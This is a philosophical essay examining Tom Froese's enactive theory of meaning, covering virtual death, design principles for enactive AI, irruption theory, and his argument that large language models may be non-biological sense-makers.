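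A protocell like that would arguably be alive, so it is no counterexample to the claim that non-living machines lack concerns. It does show that something artificial could be alive. Froese's argument excludes all software agents, whatever they do, but material artefacts have to be judged one at a time. Most of them are excluded because they don't produce themselves, though chemists might one day make some that do.

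### Does it matter now that a copy could exist later?

Suppose a device recorded the exact state of a sleeping woman and could rebuild her after her death. If she wakes up with a toothache, it hurts as much as it would have without the recording, and she wants it to stop just as badly. The recording is stored in another building, and deleting it would change nothing in her. She might take more risks if she knew about it, but only because things already matter to her. So it is puzzling that the possibility of an exact copy should determine whether an agent has concerns.

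Froese could answer that the rebuilt woman would be a different individual, and that the first one would still have died. This fits what he says about organisms. But if it is right, an individual can be exactly duplicated and still die irrevocably, so copyability alone can't rule out the software agent. The argument then depends on step 1, the claim that a virtual agent is nothing beyond its organization. Step 1 most plausibly matters because such an agent has no body that it must keep producing.

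Froese might instead say that an ending anyone can undo is no loss, so nothing the agent does really affects whether it continues. This has some force as a point about survival, but less as a point about what happens before the end, since a run could still go well or badly while it lasted. The thermostat and the uncopyable machine also show that irrevocability isn't enough to produce concern. It looks more like a consequence of being a self-producing material thing than a separate part of what makes things matter to an agent.

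Researchers in artificial life still discuss the question. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a contribution to a workshop on mortal agents, examines what mortality could mean for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase.

### Designing the conditions for an agent

Eight years before the chapter on death, Froese and the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke asked what engineers would need to do to build an agent with a perspective of its own. They started from embodied AI, which gives robots tight loops between sensors and motors instead of detailed internal models of the world. They think such a loop is necessary for a meaningful perspective but not sufficient. Jonas had made the same point with the example of a target-seeking torpedo, which can sense and steer although nothing in it is concerned about reaching the target.

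They consider adaptivity and what they call constitutive autonomy necessary for sense-making. A system has constitutive autonomy if it sustains its own identity under precarious conditions, as a cell does through autopoiesis. They don't claim that the two together are sufficient for agency. They concede in a footnote that the link between meaning and metabolism isn't logically necessary, and they want readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

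Each requirement yields a design principle:

- EAI-1: the system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- EAI-2: the system must be able to actively regulate its sensing and acting in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it has to stay within.

A designer can meet EAI-2 if allowed to choose the limit. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights and to keep the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left its range, the strengths of its incoming connections changed. He then swapped the left and right light sensors. At first the robots steered away from the light, which pushed their neurons out of range, and the connections kept changing until the neurons returned to it. Some of the robots went back to approaching lights, although they had never met this disruption during their evolution. The result is impressive,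 but Di Paolo chose the range, and Froese and Ziemke point out that the neurons could also have returned to it without the robot doing anything sensible.

Froese and Ziemke call EAI-1, the requirement that an agent generate its own identity, the "hard problem" of enactive AI. If an engineer builds the agent directly, the engineer has defined it. Evolving the agent doesn't help either, because somebody has to specify the individuals that the algorithm selects from. Engineers would instead have to design surroundings in which an agent forms itself.

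The closest example Froese and Ziemke discuss is a simulated cell by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki. Its membrane continually breaks and repairs itself on a grid of squares. When there is more raw material on one side, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the opposite side, and the cell creeps towards the richer area. Nobody programmed it to seek food; the movement comes from the same process that maintains the cell. Froese and Ziemke accepted it as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, but they knew of no artificial system that satisfied both principles with limits it had generated itself. In 2009 they left open whether metabolism was the only way to meet EAI-1 and whether a *model* of a self-producing system could also *be* one. By 2017 Froese had concluded that a model could not.

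De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009), in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, object that the two principles concentrate on the agent and neglect its environment, which an organism changes irreversibly as it lives. They propose that people interact with the system and guide it as it develops, so that human and machine create meaning together. This could well make the machine's behaviour more meaningful to people, but it wouldn't show that anything matters to the machine. De Loor and colleagues don't claim it would, and they describe first-hand experience in machines as "without a doubt inaccessible, if not absurd".

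### Habits in place of metabolism

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up the 2009 principles and look for a way around the difficult one. Following an idea of Di Paolo's, they focus on habits instead of chemistry. A habit such as smoking or drinking coffee every morning keeps itself going through repetition, and dies out if the person stops. A robot with a network of such habits would have what they call sensorimotor autonomy. The robot could evaluate a situation by whether it helped keep those habits going, and so would have norms without a metabolism.

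Kiverstein and colleagues suggest the free energy principle as the mathematics for this. The principle also fits coupled pendulums, so they need a way to distinguish agents. They propose that an agent selects among sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects each to bring, favoring those it expects to lead to outcomes it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. Their example is a bacterium simulated by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, which alternates between running and tumbling as the expected value of each changes, and which moves at least some way up a chemical gradient. Kiverstein and colleagues propose that such an agent can tell from rising free energy that it is doing badly.

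But the simulated bacterium prefers rising gradients because its programmers gave it that preference. Kiverstein and colleagues also acknowledge that most models of this kind avoid the problem of relevance by fixing in advance which actions the agent will consider. The example shows how an agent might regulate itself by a norm, but not where a norm of its own would come from, which was the reason for turning to habits.

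Other enactive theorists, including Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer, doubt that the mathematics suits living things at all. They argue that an organism's history changes what it can do next, whereas a system that keeps returning to the same set of states retains no trace of its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that their models are idealizations, and that an agent which explores as well as exploits will keep reorganizing itself. They admit that, when they wrote, nobody had built the formal models that would confirm this.

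The 2022 proposal therefore doesn't require engineers to build in metabolism. It is much less clear whether it also drops metabolism as a condition for really having concerns. In their conclusion, Kiverstein and colleagues raise an objection that they leave for further research: an agent existing only in a computer may model autonomy without having it, and real autonomy may require a material body whose processes organize themselves and distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Such a body might not need the chemistry of a cell, but it would have to do much of what metabolism does.

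Habits would not have met Froese's 2017 requirements either. Anyone who copies a robot's digital controller also copies the habits stored in it, and the robot still exists if a habit dies out. The paper is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because Kiverstein wrote the manuscript and Froese contributed comments and suggested edits. The paper also reports an objection that Froese had made in 2019 with the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi. They argued that if a simulated agent's behaviour follows entirely from deterministic rules, meaning cannot affect what the agent does.

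## Froese's later revisions: the effects of meaning and the case of language models

The point about deterministic rules applies to organisms as well as to simulated agents. If chemistry determines which way a bacterium swims, the fact that sugar is good for it seems to have no influence on where it goes. Froese's 2017 chapter explained why things matter to a living being, but not how the fact that they matter could change what it does. He has since tried to explain this, and has also changed his mind about whether only living things can make sense of the world.

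### How could meaning change what a body does?

In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) keep the earlier view that things are meaningful for living beings because such beings are precarious, adaptive and self-producing. But they argue that if life and mind are deterministic physical processes, there is "no conceptual room" for meaning to have an effect of its own.

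Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* (2026), develop the problem with an example from the debate on mental causation. Sid climbs a hill because he wants to reach the top, but also because a process in his brain triggered the climbing. If the brain process was sufficient to cause the climbing, his wanting to reach the top added nothing. A theorist can say that the want is the brain process, or the way the process is organized. Froese and colleagues reply that the organization alone then causes the climbing, and it makes no difference whether the process was aimed at anything.

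This also counts against the 2017 argument. A chemist could describe how a cell builds its membrane, runs down and swims towards sugar without mentioning that sugar is good for it. Froese and colleagues make this point about a similar idea, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's "autogen", though not about the chapter itself. The autogen is a hypothetical structure in which some molecules speed up each other's production while others assemble into a shell around them. Each process stops the other from running to exhaustion, and Deacon regards the whole as directed towards preserving itself. Froese and colleagues reply that the model contains only chemical interactions, so someone who left out any mention of purpose would predict the same behaviour.

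They raise a similar objection to researchers who study the tree of metal beads, whose behavior resembles foraging, and equate its "striving" with a physical tendency to produce entropy as fast as possible. On this view, "goal" is just another name for that tendency. The view also fits living things badly, since an organism that used up its energy as fast as it could would soon die.

Froese and colleagues derive a "Participation Criterion" from these cases. Under this criterion, behaviour directed at an end must in principle be measurably different from behaviour that isn't. They add that the difference can't consist of physiological factors that already have a full explanation of their own.

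Many philosophers would say that meaning can have an effect even when a physical cause is sufficient. A key opens a lock because of its shape. The positions of its atoms are also sufficient, but the shape still has an effect because it consists of those positions. Sid's want could likewise consist of a pattern in his brain, and without it he would have stayed at the bottom. Froese could answer that a want, unlike a shape, has a standard of success, which Sid meets only if he gets to the top. That difference is real, but it's not obvious that the standard itself has to cause anything. Someone who thinks it doesn't has little reason to look for a new theory of nature.

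Froese and Taguchi think the concept of nature needs to be revised so that physical indeterminacy can occur at the scale of living things, and not only among particles. In a note they call this a small conceptual step for scientists who already deal with inherently unpredictable phenomena, but admit that it has profound implications. The step looks larger than that, because the weather would be hard to predict even if physical law fixed every detail of it, whereas their proposal requires behaviour that the physical facts leave open.

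### Irruption theory

Froese's irruption theory describes what would happen in the gap. Froese (2024), in *Irruption and Absorption*, gives the example of stretching his arms because his back feels tense. The theory rests on three axioms, which he had already set out in *Irruption Theory* (2023):

1. A person's motivations make a difference to the body.
2. No measurement can reveal how they do so.
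3. The material processes in the body do not fully determine what the person does.

The first two seem to conflict, since scientists normally detect an influence by tracing it. The third reconciles them. If a motivation affects the body and nobody can trace the influence to its source, the effect will appear in the measurements as variability that no physiological cause explains. Froese calls this irruption. He treats the mind as a "black box" coupled to the body, whose effects an investigator can record without seeing inside. In *Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable* (2026), he uses "irruption" only for the part of the unexplained variability that comes from the mind, since an unexplained flicker in a brain recording might also be ordinary noise.

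Random disturbance alone would not get Sid up a hill. Froese and colleagues therefore add that a living body amplifies tiny disturbances until they affect behaviour, and that a history of interaction with the world has attuned it to respond to them in suitable ways. Froese illustrates this attunement with a simulated network that settles into a stable state, strengthens the connections active in that state, and is then randomly reset. After many rounds the network tends to settle into states that satisfy more of the constraints between its parts, although it receives no information about which states are better. The simulation makes it plausible that disruption can help a system to organize itself. But the programmer supplies the resets, so the simulation is not evidence that a mind causes such disruptions.

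Attunement also raises a difficulty about meaning. Suppose Sid wants to climb the hill and his sister wants to go home. According to Froese, irruptions only widen the range of things each might do, and the self-organizing body and its surroundings select the action. If so, Sid goes up and his sister goes down because of their bodies, histories and surroundings. The mind adds variability in both cases, but what each of them wants seems to affect which action results no more than it did before. Froese accepts that people do not directly control which action results, and says they can trust their bodies because past interactions have shaped them. That may be a good description of skilled action, but it leaves much of Sid's problem unsolved.

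Irruption theory also faces a difficulty with physics. Froese and colleagues point out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the previous state of the whole universe does not determine the result of a measurement, and that organisms might amplify such events. But quantum theory still fixes the probabilities of the possible results. Irruption theory needs randomness to increase when a being acts for a purpose, with no physical factor responsible. Froese and colleagues present this as going "one step further" than indeterminism, and this is the step a physicist would be most likely to resist.

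The theory also changes the role of self-production. In the 2017 account, a closed network of processes made the organism an individual. In irruption theory, the living system has to be incomplete, or nothing could irrupt into it. Froese's review of a new annotated edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, which appeared in 2026, seems to go in the same direction. According to OIST's *ECSU updates (September 2026)* (2026), he reads the book as a thought experiment that pushes autopoietic closure "until it fails", and he ends with a contingency that restores the world's independence. This criticizes closure as a complete account of life, but it doesn't imply that a being could have concerns without producing itself.

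### What would count as evidence

Froese proposes to measure irruption with entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty. The entropy rate of a process is how uncertain its next state remains once all its earlier states are known. A series of fair coin tosses has an entropy rate of one bit per toss, and a perfectly regular clock has a rate of zero. Irruption theory predicts that the entropy rate of some bodily process will rise when a person acts on an intention.

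A good test would compare two movements that are as alike as possible, such as a person raising an arm and a machine lifting the same arm along the same path. More variability in the first case would fit the theory, but it could also arise because a person who raises an arm uses different nerves and muscles and is probably more alert. Experimenters could rule out such causes one by one, but they could never show that none remained. Froese and colleagues accept that purpose should be a "hypothesis of last resort", to be used only where no immediate physiological cause has been found, but such a cause may still be found later.

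Froese regards some of his group's results as encouraging. Researchers often expect people's brain activity to synchronize when they interact well. In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, Froese, Loh and Putri (2024) ask whether personal involvement might briefly desynchronize it instead. OIST reports that the group's findings so far suggest it may. The group also found that people using a device that conveys their surroundings through touch did not necessarily perceive better when they moved it voluntarily. Froese takes disorder of this kind to be the sign that a mind is at work.

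But the theory also predicts that variability will disappear from the measurements when the body affects experience, as in perception. Froese calls this absorption. Closer to Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory*, a summary that he checked in February 2026, describes synchronized brain activity as the trace absorption leaves. People who interact are acting and perceiving almost all the time, so the theory could be made to fit either result. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance which moments count as action and which as perception, and how large the change in variability should be.

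The 2024 article makes some more specific predictions. Action and perception should interfere with each other, so the body should keep the processes behind them apart in space or time. Froese notes that motor and sensory regions of the brain are mostly distinct. This is weak support, because anatomists knew it long before the theory and have other explanations for it. He also says the mathematics of irruption and absorption still needs to be worked out. For now the theory is a proposal about how to interpret noise, and none of the findings requires that interpretation.

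### From patterns of language to the AI dilemma

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that the models' fluency shows how patterned human language is, and is not a sign of mind. People rely on stock phrases, familiar turns of argument and shared habits of speech, and a model that captures these patterns can produce text that means something to its readers without understanding any of it. Another version of the paper has the blunter title *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*.

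The philosopher Christoph Durt has since refined the idea. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, he distinguishes the context in which people use words from the "co-text", the other words around them. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the host understands a request to shut the window because they are sitting in the same cold room. A model has only the words, but Durt thinks models compensate remarkably well for the missing context because the texts they learn from are intertwined with the situations in which people make sense of things.

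Froese now draws a different conclusion from the same competence. He does so in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, an article that PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists as forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. His "AI dilemma" comes from four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Linguistic competence of the kind that language models display requires sense-making.
2. Only a living being can make sense of things.
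3. Language models have this competence.
4. Language models are not alive.

Enactive and embodied theorists have long held the first two claims, and could do so without difficulty while the third was false. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that computers could beat people at chess but could not hold an open conversation. Embodied theorists attributed this failure to the lack of a common sense that is rooted in the body and that nobody could write down as rules. Froese says that language models have now overcome the commonsense knowledge problem in practice. Since he also accepts that they are not alive, he has to reject either claim 1 or claim 2.

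He rejects claim 2, in opposition to the astrophysicist Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and the physicist Marcelo Gleiser. Their book *The Blind Spot* (2024) criticizes scientists for leaving human experience out of their picture of the world. Shortly before it came out, Frank wrote in Big Think that experience is "the precondition, the prerequisite, for everything else". In the book's chapter on cognition, the three say that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance, or picking out what matters in a situation.

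One of Froese's two arguments against them is that their position gets much of its force from the failures of earlier AI systems, so it loses that force once the failures stop. This seems right up to a point. A theorist who cited the frame problem as evidence that machines lack a meaningful perspective has to count success at picking out what is relevant as some evidence against that view. But Frank and colleagues could say that a user has already picked out much of what is relevant by the time the model receives a question. An organism has to find out what its problems are. A model can also do some of this when a request is vague, although it still starts from something that a person wants.

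Froese's other argument is that if a model can be competent with language without making sense of anything, it becomes harder for Frank and colleagues to insist that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience, because human cognition might be able to do without that experience. This argument is less convincing, because humans may depend on experience to learn and use language even if a machine can reach similar results by another route, just as birds need to flap their wings to fly even though aeroplanes don't.

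The 2023 paper also suggests a way to avoid the dilemma. Competence with language may require sense-making, but the people who wrote the training texts did it. Similarly, a traveller with a map can find a mountain pass without knowing the region, because somebody else explored it first. On this view, claim 1 is true of language as a whole but false of each system that uses it. Froese could reply that a model also deals with situations that none of those writers described, so it must work out for itself what is relevant. That is the best argument for his new position, though working out what is relevant to a user's question is not the same as having something at stake in the answer.

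### What the new view gives up

In 2017 Froese held that a meaningful perspective belongs to an individual that can die, a potential he called "intrinsic to biological existence". *Sense-Making Reconsidered* gives up the premise that only a living, mortal individual can have such a perspective. Giving this up doesn't affect the claim that a precarious, self-producing life is *enough* for things to matter, so bacteria can still have concerns.

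Froese describes language models as a new, non-biological form of sense-maker with a "distinctive, technologically-mediated embodiment". He does not say in the abstract whether they have concerns, are precarious, or experience anything. He asks enactive theorists to work out which aspects of sense-making are universal and which depend on organic life.

If language models make sense of things in the full enactive sense, then things are good or bad for them and so matter to them. In that case, the central claim of the 2017 chapter, that things matter only to beings that can die, is false. If models make sense of things in a weaker way, without anything being good or bad for them, Froese can keep that claim. But he would then have separated meaning from mattering, and his earlier argument was meant to explain one by the other.

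Froese also can't both keep his argument against virtual death unchanged and apply it to language models, because in it he denied that anything that is only a formal structure has a perspective. He can now say that a language model is more than its program, because it also involves machines, people and physical infrastructure. Or he can say that a formal structure can make sense of things after all.

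### Individuality, norms and something to lose

Other enactive writers think claim 2 should stand. *Transforming Agency* concludes that language models lack the individuality and the norms of their own that an autonomous agent needs. A language model is produced by a training process that engineers set up, whereas a cell is produced by its own activity. Answering a question normally leaves the model's stored parameters unchanged, and its standards of good and bad answers also come from the training. It is not even clear what the individual would be, since one set of parameters can support thousands of conversations at once.

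The appeal to a technological embodiment might help with the first of these points. The same general type of model can control robots, and companies keep running the models that people find useful, so a model's behaviour affects whether it continues. But the same is true of a thermostat, which its owner replaces if it stops working well. Unless the model does something to maintain the machines and the demand that keep it going, the standard it has to meet is still its owner's. EcoBot-II came closer, because its foraging could in principle have fed the microbes that powered it.

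Precariousness is a further problem. People who talk to each other can lose a friend, a job or an argument, and they choose their words with those risks in mind. Social media users write "unalive" for "kill" because a moderator might remove what they have to say. A language model can produce the word and explain why people use it, but it has no message of its own that a moderator could suppress. Froese could answer that this begs the question, since he is asking whether sense-making must always involve such risks. The critics have shown that models lack several features of living sense-makers, but they still have to explain how models pick out what is relevant so well without making sense of anything. The 2023 paper is probably their best attempt.

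Froese's two revisions also conflict. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software then picks one, usually with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but follows exactly from its starting value. Engineers design digital chips so that small physical fluctuations don't change the result. If Froese and Taguchi are right that meaning can have no effect of its own in a deterministic system, then meaning has no such effect in a language model, however well the model writes.

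Engineers could use a physical source of randomness instead, but nobody would think that adding one to a pocket calculator made it understand arithmetic. Froese might locate the indeterminacy in the larger system of people and machines that a model belongs to. But then the people may be the ones making sense of things, whereas the new article treats the models themselves as sense-makers.
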